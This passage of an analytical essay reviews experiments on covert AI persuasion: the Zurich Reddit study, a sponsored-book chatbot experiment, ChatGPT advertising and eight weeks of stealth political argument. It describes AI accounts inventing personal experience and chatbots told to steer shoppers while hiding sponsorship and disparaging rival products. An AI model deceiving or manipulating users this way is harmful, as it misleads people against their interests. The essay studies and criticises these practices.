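For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model compared them in pairs until one was left. An account posted the winner, typically about 15 minutes later. These were the results:

| Comments | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
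| AI, trained on past winners | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers concluded that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The personalised AI comments also did better than 99% of individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The researchers described this level as "critically approaching" thresholds that experts link to existential risks from AI.

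### The dispute and the withdrawal

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university's ethics commission replied that it had given the principal investigator a formal warning but had no legal power to stop a paper. It also thought that the risks had been minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

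On 26 April the moderators told the forum's users about the experiment. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit banned the accounts. Within days the university announced that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish. The researchers also closed public access to the draft, but Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a copy the site had downloaded.

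The ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible and to obey the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from the "values based arguments" the committee had considered to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

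The university later told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had begun the study only after leaving the university in September 2024, so responsibility lay with the researchers. That account is hard to reconcile with the draft, which cites the university's ethics approval, and it leaves unclear what force the formal warning had.

*Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports the researchers' defence that people who have consented to an experiment don't behave like people who are unaware of one, "just as they would be in the presence of bad actors". This is a real difficulty in studying covert influence, but it doesn't explain why the researchers failed to consult the moderators, who said they would have refused. Nor does it excuse the instructions to the profiling model, which falsely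 stated that the users had given informed consent and told the model not to worry about ethics.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had recently tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) reports that OpenAI recruited testers to evaluate the arguments. That method harms nobody on the forum, but it measures what testers think of an argument, not whether a poster changes their mind. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, was more concerned about the forum itself, since people may stop debating there if they suspect they are talking to bots. The researchers eventually issued what they called a "full and deeply felt apology".

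### Whether the AI comments beat the human ones

None of this affects whether the figures are right. The main problem with them is that the researchers randomly assigned posts to three kinds of AI comment but did not randomise between AI and human comments. The human commenters chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. A fair test would have randomly assigned each eligible post a comment from either an AI or a recruited person.

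An invented example shows how much effort could matter. Suppose 85 of every 100 human comments are quick remarks and 15 are carefully argued, and that 1% of the quick remarks and 12% of the careful arguments win a delta. The human average is then about 2.7%, as in the draft. An AI that always argued carefully, but no better than the careful humans, would win a delta 12% of the time and appear more than four times as persuasive as people.

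The political scientist Kevin Munger objects in *do not worry about ethical implications* that the study controlled for neither effort nor truth. An invented story of abuse may move a reader more than anything an honest commenter can offer. The comparison with individual users partly addresses the objection, since regular commenters presumably put in more effort than passers-by, but they too chose which posts to comment on. Someone worried about propaganda might reasonably reply that tireless effort and a willingness to lie are what make AI accounts dangerous, but that does not show that an AI argues better than a person who tries equally hard.

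Some features of the study favoured human commenters or removed an obvious bias. The researchers counted only human comments that replied directly to a post, and credited them with any delta awarded later in the same exchange. They also reported that the result held after they adjusted for how soon each comment appeared, so the AI's quick replies probably don't explain it.

In the randomised part of the study, personalised comments won deltas only 1.2 percentage points more often than generic ones. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is roughly −7 to 10 points. Personal profiling, the most intrusive part of the experiment, therefore had no detectable benefit, although a modest one remains possible.

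### Missing posts and possible bots

The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped every post that was later deleted, which left 478. Munger calls this "classic post-treatment bias", meaning that the researchers filtered their data based on something that happened after the AI commented. If people who changed their minds were more likely to leave their posts up, the AI would look more persuasive than it was. Munger thinks this could account for the whole effect.

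Deletion could have caused more than half of the AI's apparent advantage, but probably not all of it. The draft's figures imply about 70 deltas on the 478 surviving posts, or 14.6%. Even if the AI won no deltas on the 583 deleted posts, its rate over all 1,061 would be about 6.6%, still almost two and a half times the human rate of 2.7%.

Reddit hid the comments of 21 of the 34 AI accounts from other users within the first two weeks. Hidden comments cannot win deltas, so including them would have lowered the AI's score. The researchers did not explain how they handled these comments.

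Alpert and Adams raise the possibility that some of the posters were bots too, in which case the study partly measured whether one AI could persuade another. Undisclosed AI might also have written some of the "human" comments. Nobody knows how common either was, and the researchers did not check for either.

Even a delta from a real person is a loose measure of persuasion. The poster alone decides whether to award one, on a forum whose purpose is to reward good objections. In an example from the draft, someone who wanted higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects awards a delta and thanks the commenter for pointing out "factors that I previously ignored". This person may have reversed their opinion or only qualified it slightly. The researchers did not ask posters for their views before and after the exchange, or check whether any change lasted.

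### Whether anyone noticed

According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This is weak evidence that nobody noticed, because someone can suspect a bot without saying so. The moderators' announcement assured users that the forum's Rule 3 did not prevent them from discussing the fake accounts there, which suggests that the rule normally discouraged such accusations. The researchers also planned, in a passage Munger quotes, to delete any comment that mentioned being AI-generated and discard the post, so the most obvious giveaways would have been left out of the results.

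The study also did not test whether secrecy made the comments more persuasive. That would have required another group of comments labelled as AI-written. If the labelled comments had won just as many deltas, the concealment would still have been deceptive, but it would not have been what made the unlabelled comments persuasive.

There is now better evidence that AI can out-argue people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports preregistered experiments in which AI was reliably more persuasive than skilled, well-paid human opponents. It is therefore believable that the AI accounts on Reddit were more persuasive than people, but not that they were three to six times as persuasive.

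### What the comments contained

After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI's comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, June 2026) analyzed the 1,532 comments, which had a median length of 226 words. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model, Llama 3.3, to label each comment for references to identity, for agreement and claims to authority, and for mental shortcuts that the argument relied on or encouraged.

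| What the comment did | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with or corrected the other person | 93.3% |
| Cited an outside source, such as a law or research | 74.8% |
| Conceded a point or partly agreed | 72.6% |
| Claimed authority from personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referred to the identity of the reader or a group | 46.1% |
| Claimed an identity of its own | 42.9% |
| Used a vivid case as evidence that something is common | 43.8% |
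| Judged likelihood by how well something fits a stereotype or story | 40.5% |
| Dismissed or left out contrary evidence | 24.4% |
| Claimed formal expertise or training | 3.9% |

The invented experiences are the most troubling result, since an AI has no personal experience to draw on. The high rate of disagreement is not very informative, because the forum requires direct replies to challenge the post. The figure for references to identity does not show that the AI tailored almost half of its comments to the person reading them, because the label is broad. In one of Jaidka and Ahmed's examples, it applies to a comment that only mentions teenagers.

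Two people checked the model's labels for mental shortcuts on 400 cases and agreed with the model about 95% of the time. Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge that this figure is probably too high, because they had used the same cases to improve the model's instructions. In their abstract, they list confirmation bias, the dismissal of contrary evidence, as one of the especially common shortcuts, although four others were more frequent.

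The analysis cannot show which tactics worked, because Jaidka and Ahmed studied only the text and did not compare comments that won deltas with comments that failed. Even that comparison would have been hard to interpret, because the AI might have used personal stories mainly on subjects where people change their minds easily. The archive also does not record which model wrote a comment or whether the comment was personalised. To find out whether invented experience persuades people, an experimenter would have to add it to some arguments at random and leave it out of others.

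Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI claimed authority and disagreed far more often than people did in earlier studies of the forum. They did not compare its comments with human comments in the same threads, so the differences may partly reflect the subjects discussed. The differences may also arise because a model picked each comment from 16 candidates and could have favoured the most confident-sounding one.

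### How closely this resembles 1957

As with Vicary's popcorn claim, a striking figure spread without a published paper to support it, and details changed in the retelling. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* repeated, in a headline, the claim that AI posts were three to six times as persuasive as those by humans. Swissinfo described bots that invented opinions for the forum's members to debate, but the members had posted the opinions and the bots had replied.

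Both claims also rested on a poor comparison. Vicary compared a cinema's sales during six weeks of flashes with its usual sales, and the Reddit researchers compared their AI's comments with whatever people happened to write.

Vicary never produced his data, whereas the Reddit researchers preregistered their study and wrote down their method, sample sizes and confidence intervals, so critics could identify the missing posts and calculate how much they might matter. The comments also survive, so other researchers can check what the AI wrote and try to match it with the deltas on the forum. The preregistration and surviving comments can't fix the comparison with human commenters, because the researchers never planned a randomised one.

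## Shopping chatbots that steer buyers to sponsored products

The Reddit study had no randomised comparison with human commenters and no labelled AI comments. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) avoided both problems by using an online bookshop built for the research, and its results are the strongest experimental evidence that AI can covertly steer consumers. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one to receive afterwards from a real catalogue of 5,495. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better on average than the rest, and a shopper unaffected by the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

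### Five versions of a bookshop

In the search version, participants typed a query and got pages of ten books, with two sponsored ones at the top of each page. In the four chat versions, participants told an AI assistant what they liked, and it showed them five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. The assistant ran on one of five models: Qwen3 235b, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2. About 400 people used each version of the shop.

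| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Listed them first | 22.4% | 18.3% to 26.5% |
| Chat placement | Listed them first, with the catalogue's own descriptions | 26.8% | 22.5% to 31.2% |
| Active persuasion | Listed them first, and the model talked them up | 61.2% | 56.4% to 65.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | The same, with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 50.6% to 60.4% |
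| Concealed persuasion | Active persuasion, with orders to avoid suspicion | 40.7% | 35.9% to 45.5% |

Placement alone had little effect, although hardly anyone detected it. The chat result can be distinguished from the 20% expected by chance and the search result can't, but the two differ by only 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be luck.

Salvi and colleagues write that persuasion nearly triples the rate at which people choose sponsored products. That figure compares the persuading chatbot with the search page, which differ in both interface and persuasion. A cleaner comparison is with the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. The persuading chatbot's rate was 34.4 percentage points higher, an effect size (d) of about 0.74. Trappey's two pooled estimates for subliminal advertising were 0.00 and 0.12.

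The name "concealed persuasion" is a little misleading because both versions hid the intent. The researchers had already told the models in the active version never to mention sponsorship or their persuasive aim. The concealed version added an instruction to be subtle, which reduced the effect by 20.5 points but still left it 13.9 points above chat placement (a d of about 0.3).

Labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. Labels may therefore do nothing or may remove almost half of the effect of persuasion. More than half the participants who saw labels still chose a sponsored book, so labels did not cancel the persuasion.

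The comparisons between the active version and the last two versions are also not strictly randomised, because the researchers ran the first three versions from 19 to 26 January 2026 and the other two from 9 to 11 February, with new participants. They recruited both groups in the same way, so a large difference between the groups is unlikely, but a smaller one could still matter for a gap of only 5.7 points.

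### How the models sold the books

The persuading models had instructions to nudge people strongly and make sponsored books look much more attractive, "in however way you deem more effective". This is very close to Klenk's definition of manipulation, which depends on choosing whatever method works. The labelled chatbot had the same instructions, so by that definition it manipulated people who had been told what it was doing.

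The instructions for the two unlabelled versions also said that the users had consented to being deceived. This was broadly true, because the researchers recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, and told them the truth at the end. The Zurich researchers had told their profiling model something similar, but it was false.

To find out what the models did, Salvi and colleagues had three other AI models check every book description in 1,207 conversations for eleven tactics. They counted a tactic only if all three agreed it was present. On a test sample of 75 descriptions, the results mostly matched the judgement of two human coders.

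In the active version, the models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books. They also more often linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes (by 65 points), made claims about the books' reception that the catalogue didn't support (43 points) and used their popularity as a selling point (33 points). Claims that the catalogue showed to be false were only 3 points more common.

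The models hedged about the other four books 55 points more often, for instance by calling a book well written "though some readers found the pacing slow". They were also 42 points more likely to give them a flat description that included little more than the genre. With sponsorship labels on screen, the models behaved in nearly the same way, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

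Readers chose a sponsored book more often in conversations with more hedging and more flat descriptions of rival books. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models persuade more by diminishing the alternatives than by praising the sponsored book. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result. The researchers did not control when the models hedged, and the models may have hedged more with readers who were easy to persuade. The models also praised nearly every sponsored book, which left almost no conversations without praise for comparison, so this analysis could miss even a large effect of praise.

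When told to be subtle, the models personalised less and mostly stopped giving rival books flat descriptions. Descriptions of sponsored books had been 67 words longer than the others, and the gap fell to 29 words. The prompt had told the models to keep the lengths similar, so that rule may account for some of the 20-point loss from concealment. A company that experimented with its prompts might find a way to hide the steering with a smaller loss.

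The differences between models are uncertain. In the active version, the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. In the concealed version, it ranged from 28.7% with DeepSeek to 50.6% with Gemini. None of these gaps was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but each model had only about 80 shoppers per version, which is too few to show that the models are equally persuasive.

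### Who noticed

After the task, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed "any bias" in the assistant's recommendations. Those who said yes saw every book from their session and marked the ones the assistant seemed to favour. A person's detection score was the share of marked books that were sponsored. People who said no scored zero.

| Version | Reported bias | Correct, among those who did | Detection score |
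|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The score for active persuasion was only 17.9% because 77.7% of participants reported no bias and got zero. The minority who did report bias were usually right about which books the assistant had pushed, so the score understates how well they identified them. Someone who reported bias and then marked a book at random would have scored higher than the group, at 20% on average.

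The labelled version suggests that many people who answered no to the question about bias had noticed the promotion. Everyone in that version was shown a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and the word "Sponsored" appeared next to those products, yet 60% reported no bias. Most of them probably didn't miss both. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants did not connect the label with the question about bias. A shopper may also have known that a book was sponsored, thought the advice fair anyway, and sincerely answered no. Answering yes also led to another question, which gave participants a small reason to answer no, since they were paid a flat fee.

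A forced-choice question would have made everyone name the book they thought the assistant was promoting. Its result depends on how often the people who said no would have been right (g):

forced-choice score = 17.9% + 77.7% × g

If they had only been guessing, g would be 20% and the total about 33%. If half of them had picked correctly, the total would be about 57%. If they had done as well as those who reported bias, it would be about 80%. The published data are not enough to tell which of these is right, and the possibilities range from hardly anyone noticing to nearly everyone.

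A forced choice would also have been flawed, because shoppers who had no idea which book was promoted might have named the one they chose. In the active version, that answer would be right about 61% of the time. One solution is to test other people, as Strahan and colleagues did with their flashed words. New participants could read the conversations and try to pick the promoted book from each set of five. That would measure how visible the steering was to someone looking for it, but not what the shoppers had noticed.

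Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had already asked participants a more demanding question in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024). In January 2024, they had 528 people in Britain chat with a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels and then say which they would buy. The assistant secretly favoured one novel. Participants earned £2 for correctly saying whether the bot had tried to influence them and, if so, towards which book.

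Despite the paper's title, 61% noticed the steering, and 96% of those named the right book. The payment may have made people think harder, but they also had only two books to compare, and the instructions said that the bot served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. We can't tell which of these differences made detection so much more common than in the e-book experiment. The steering still shifted the choices of people who noticed it, so noticing did not protect them much.

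Even so, the chatbot in the e-book experiment almost certainly influenced some people who reported no bias. Active persuasion raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points, but only 22.3% of participants reported bias. Even if all of them chose a sponsored book because of the chatbot, the other participants would account for at least 12 points of the increase. With concealed persuasion, 14.6% reported bias and the effect was 13.9 points, so people who reported bias could account for all of it.

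### A dollar or the book

To test whether people valued the books they had been steered towards, the researchers offered each participant one dollar in place of the chosen book. Under active persuasion, 37.6% kept the book, compared with 33.1% after search placement and 30.3% after chat placement. No two versions differed significantly.

The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let people decide again. The share keeping their book fell by 5.2 percentage points under active persuasion and by about the same amount with labels or concealment. It fell by 3.2 points under chat placement and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points under search placement. Under active persuasion, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book switched to the dollar, and five people switched from the dollar to the book.

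Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models created "genuine conviction". They argue that people who had merely gone along with the chatbot would have readily given up the book. But about two-thirds of participants did give it up for a dollar, though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. In a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone took the cash. People who don't much mind which book they get would also keep it at similar rates, however they chose it. The test does make it unlikely that persuasion left people with books they valued far less than ones they would have found themselves.

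The drop after users learned the truth is also hard to attribute to persuasion alone. Some users changed their minds even when the chatbot had only listed sponsored books first, without arguing for them. They may have disliked learning that the shop had been rigged.

### How far the result carries

The dollar test is relevant to the weakest part of the design, which is that the choice mattered little to participants. They spent none of their own money, and the catalogue came from lists of the decade's best books, so a wrong choice would rarely have been terrible. Many participants were probably almost indifferent, as in the experiments on thirst. Active persuasion would probably sway fewer people if they were choosing a laptop or a pension.

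The chatbot also controlled most of what participants could see. It turned their requests into catalogue searches, showed five books at a time and, in the persuasion versions, wrote the descriptions. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, as they could when shopping at home. As a result, a participant who got a dull description of a good novel had few ways to find out that it was good. None of this explains the gap between persuasion and placement in the chat versions, since both showed five books with the sponsored one first.

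Each participant shopped only once. Over months, people might come to trust an assistant more, or they might notice the steering and stop listening. Two other features of the experiment probably made the effect smaller than it could be. The software chose the sponsored books at random, whereas a real advertiser would want the assistant to promote a book only to people likely to enjoy it. And because one in every five books was sponsored, the model often had to promote a poor match.

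*From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) gives some idea of the scale outside the laboratory. It links people's real chats with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to records of the web pages they visited. Among people who had shown no recent interest in a brand, 7.2% searched Google for it in the week after an assistant recommended it, compared with 2.9% in similar earlier weeks. The share who visited a page for the brand on a retailer's site rose from 0.8% to 1.8%.

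One percentage point is far less than 34, but everybody in the bookshop had to pick a book, while most people who hear about a running watch don't go shopping for one. In relative terms, both figures more than doubled. The comparison is still rough, because the assistant's recommendations were unpaid and the researchers could not see purchases. The researchers work for Scrunch AI, a marketing-measurement firm, and did not disclose how many people they had tracked. Nobody had randomised the recommendations, so some users may have been about to look up the brand anyway. Rival brands that the assistant had not named in the same answer gained much less, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

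### Advertisements inside the answer

A chatbot can also put an advertisement in an answer when the user isn't shopping. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that did this. It sorted each conversation into one of 576 topics, inferred the user's age, interests and personality from the chat, and picked a product at random from a list of ten for that topic. It then mentioned the product in its reply. For example, someone planning a trip to Seoul might get a suggestion from a travel brand.

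The researchers tested this chatbot with and without a notice about advertising, and compared both versions with a chatbot that carried no advertisements. Of the people shown the notice, 49% did not spot any advertisements. That appears to be 29 people out of 59, so the true figure could be from about 36% to 62%. Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers with none. Once they learned about the advertisements, they called the practice manipulative and intrusive.

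Tang and colleagues found that participants generally noticed the products but did not necessarily think of them as advertisements, so much depends on how the question is worded, as with the question about bias. This is a clear case of a visible message with a hidden intent. Because the study measured opinions of the chatbot rather than purchases, it is better evidence that people can fail to recognise such advertising than that the advertising increases sales.

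AI advertising may not need personal profiles to work. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which AI-written advertisements beat human-written ones when they used general persuasion techniques, but only matched them when both were tailored to the reader's personality. The Reddit researchers likewise found no detectable benefit from profiling.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up an experiment in which Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 models to favour a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended it. The follow-up tested requests that an ordinary user could add to a question. The most effective one made sponsored recommendations 47 times rarer on average in ten open-source models and eliminated them in two from OpenAI. As the title suggests, asking for a table helps a lot. A table probably makes it harder to leave out the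 cheaper flight or describe it in half a sentence, as the bookshop models did with rival books. However, users have to suspect that a chatbot might be steering them before they would think to ask for one.

### What companies do now

OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and says it does not do what the persuading bookshop did. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements are clearly labelled and do not influence the answers. They appear in the free and cheapest paid versions, and free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. Chief executive Sam Altman promised that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you" in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

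ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October 2026 the business covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it. The same source puts ChatGPT's audience at over 1.2 billion people a week. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes a further format, picture advertisements that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image.

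The conversation influences which advertisement someone sees. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model works out from several messages what the user wants before an auction decides which advertisement to show. Google has put advertisements in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, since October 2024. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that Google chooses these advertisements using the question and the AI's answer, and that Microsoft also uses signals from conversations.

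These practices resemble the bookshop's placement versions more than its persuasion versions, although none of the five versions combined placement with a label. The e-book experiment is therefore evidence of what a company could do if it let advertisers influence the answers, not of what ChatGPT does today. Users largely have to trust OpenAI's promise, because they cannot see the instructions a model receives. Honest labelling may also reduce trust. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which people trusted an AI less when a product they had asked for came with an advertising notice, because the AI then seemed less neutral.

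One new format comes closer to persuasion. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let a user who clicks on an advertisement chat with an AI agent sponsored by the business. The sponsorship is disclosed, so the closest match in the bookshop is persuasion with labels, where 55.5% chose a sponsored book. The match is loose because someone who clicks on an advertisement has already shown some interest in the product and can presumably return to ChatGPT for a second opinion.

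## Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued by stealth

Everyone in the bookshop experiment had come to choose a book, so the chatbot always had a chance to sell one. A chatbot that people use for recipes, homework and emails can push a political view only when they bring up the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot can influence political views under those conditions. They ran a preregistered, randomised field experiment on people's ordinary use of a chatbot the researchers had built.

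The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

| Treatment | Effect size (d) | Shift on a two-answer policy question |
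|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation moved people about 11 times as far on one measure and 21 times as far on the other. The larger ratio is less reliable because the "1 point" used to calculate it could have been rounded from anything between 0.5 and 1.5.

If the groups were equal in size and everyone finished, a simple comparison would put the 95% confidence interval at about −0.05 to 0.12 for the covert effect and 0.27 to 0.45 for the open conversation. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow both intervals, but the covert one would exclude zero only if people's answers before and after the eight weeks had a correlation above 0.9, which would be unusually high. So the covert result is probably null, but it is still informative because the study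 would very likely have detected an effect of even 0.2.

### Force and exposure

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, split persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A person must first receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to receive the message, so they measure only acceptance, or how much one exposure changes people's minds. They don't measure how many people would encounter the message in ordinary life, or how often.

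Suppose a town has 10,000 voters. A campaign offers them a conversation with an AI so forceful that it changes the minds of 20 out of every 100 people who have it. Only one voter in a hundred accepts the offer:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 20 minds changed

Meanwhile, 5,000 of the voters read a slanted sentence in a chatbot's answer every day for eight weeks. Each sentence has a thousandth of the force of the conversation, so it changes the mind of only one reader in 5,000. If the effects simply add up:

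5,000 × 56 × 0.0002 = 56 minds changed

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect of a conversation with an AI remained after a month. If the effect of each sentence faded at that rate, about 3% a day, the weak message would still have about 27 converts at the end of the eight weeks, more than the conversation had before its effect began to fade.

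In the real experiment, the chatbot did not make covert arguments every day. Whether it did depended on what people asked, so the low total effect could mean that the arguments were weak or that people seldom encountered them.

### When people do engage

AI is clearly persuasive when it has someone's attention. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with an AI or a human persuader. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

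| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The human persuaders had reason to try hard, since the best in most of the groups could win up to £1,000. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

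The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Under these limits, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones.

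In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports a similarly large effect, with AI conversations increasing petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. In that research, however, the treatments that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. A tiny effect on attitudes, like the one after eight weeks of covert argument, is therefore weaker evidence about what people would do.

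Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. In their first experiment, with 12,988 people, a chatbot increased support by 20.3 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees, and a video of 30 to 60 seconds increased it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved people 13.6 points and an advertisement moved them 5.9. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used an adjusted figure from an earlier study for the advertisement.

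The 20.3 points are close to the 21 that Velez and colleagues got from one open conversation, so the participants were not unusually stubborn and the policy was not unusually hard to argue about.

The figures for the advertisements also suggest how much paying people for their attention can inflate an effect. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on two earlier experiments, estimates that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Opinions on college fees are probably easier to change than votes, which explains some of the gap. But people outside a survey also skip videos, and the survey participants were not free to talk to the chatbot about something else.

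### Weak arguments or few chances

A participant who never mentioned the policy in effect used the unmodified chatbot. The average effect on the whole covert group therefore depends on how many people raised the topic:

average effect = share who raised it × effect on those who did

| Share who ever raised the policy | Effect on those people (d) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
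| 50% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.03 |

If about one person in eleven raised the policy, covert argument reached few people but was as persuasive as the open conversation. If everyone raised it, covert argument had only a weak effect on each person.

Researchers can settle this with the conversation logs by comparing people in the covert group who mentioned the policy with people in the unmodified chatbot's group who did. This comparison is fair because the two chatbots behave identically until someone first mentions the policy, so the hidden instructions can't affect who mentions it. Comparing people within the covert group who did and didn't mention it would be misleading, because people who talk to a chatbot about economic policy probably differ from people who don't. If a tenth of each group raised the policy, the fair comparison would involve only about 105 people on each side, with a margin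 of error of about 0.27. That would be just enough to distinguish an effect of 0.36 from zero, but not an effect half as large.

A future experiment could randomise exposure as well. Researchers might have some participants ask their chatbot one question a week about the economy and let the others use theirs as usual. If the covert effect grew with the number of questions, lack of opportunity would be the main explanation.

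The arguments may well have been weak too. An AI that persuades mainly by making many claims loses much of its advantage when it has to fit them into an answer about something else. The bookshop chatbots likewise sold fewer sponsored books when they had to be subtle. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue for a side changed people's positions, while the same models giving ordinary information had no detectable effect. A chatbot that slips a counterargument into a useful answer presumably has an effect somewhere between the two.

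Openness probably did not make the open conversation more persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people talked to the same chatbot with different notices. Telling them that it intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a similar warning made no detectable difference in conversations about conspiracy theories. If secrecy has any effect of its own, it should have helped the covert chatbot.

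Secrecy helps only if users don't notice the persuasion, however, and a user whose chatbot keeps disagreeing about one policy may become suspicious. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. A short message saying that the AI was biased against the participant's party reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 28%, and people who saw the message argued back more. Users who notice a slant themselves might react similarly. To find out, researchers would have to ask what people noticed in the conversations where the policy came up, since a general question after eight weeks would mostly test their memory. But a 28% reduction would only lower 0.36 to 0.26, which is still far above 0.034.

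Dropouts could also distort the result. People who dislike a chatbot that contradicts them may stop using it or take their political questions to another one, which would reduce their exposure. If the most irritated users also skipped the final survey, the covert chatbot would look more persuasive than it was. Comparing usage and dropout between the covert and unmodified groups would reveal most of these problems.

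Timing also favours the open conversation, which came at the end of the study, when some of the covert arguments may have been weeks old. This can explain only part of the gap. If 36% to 42% of the 21 points had remained after a month, the effect would still have been about 8 or 9 points.

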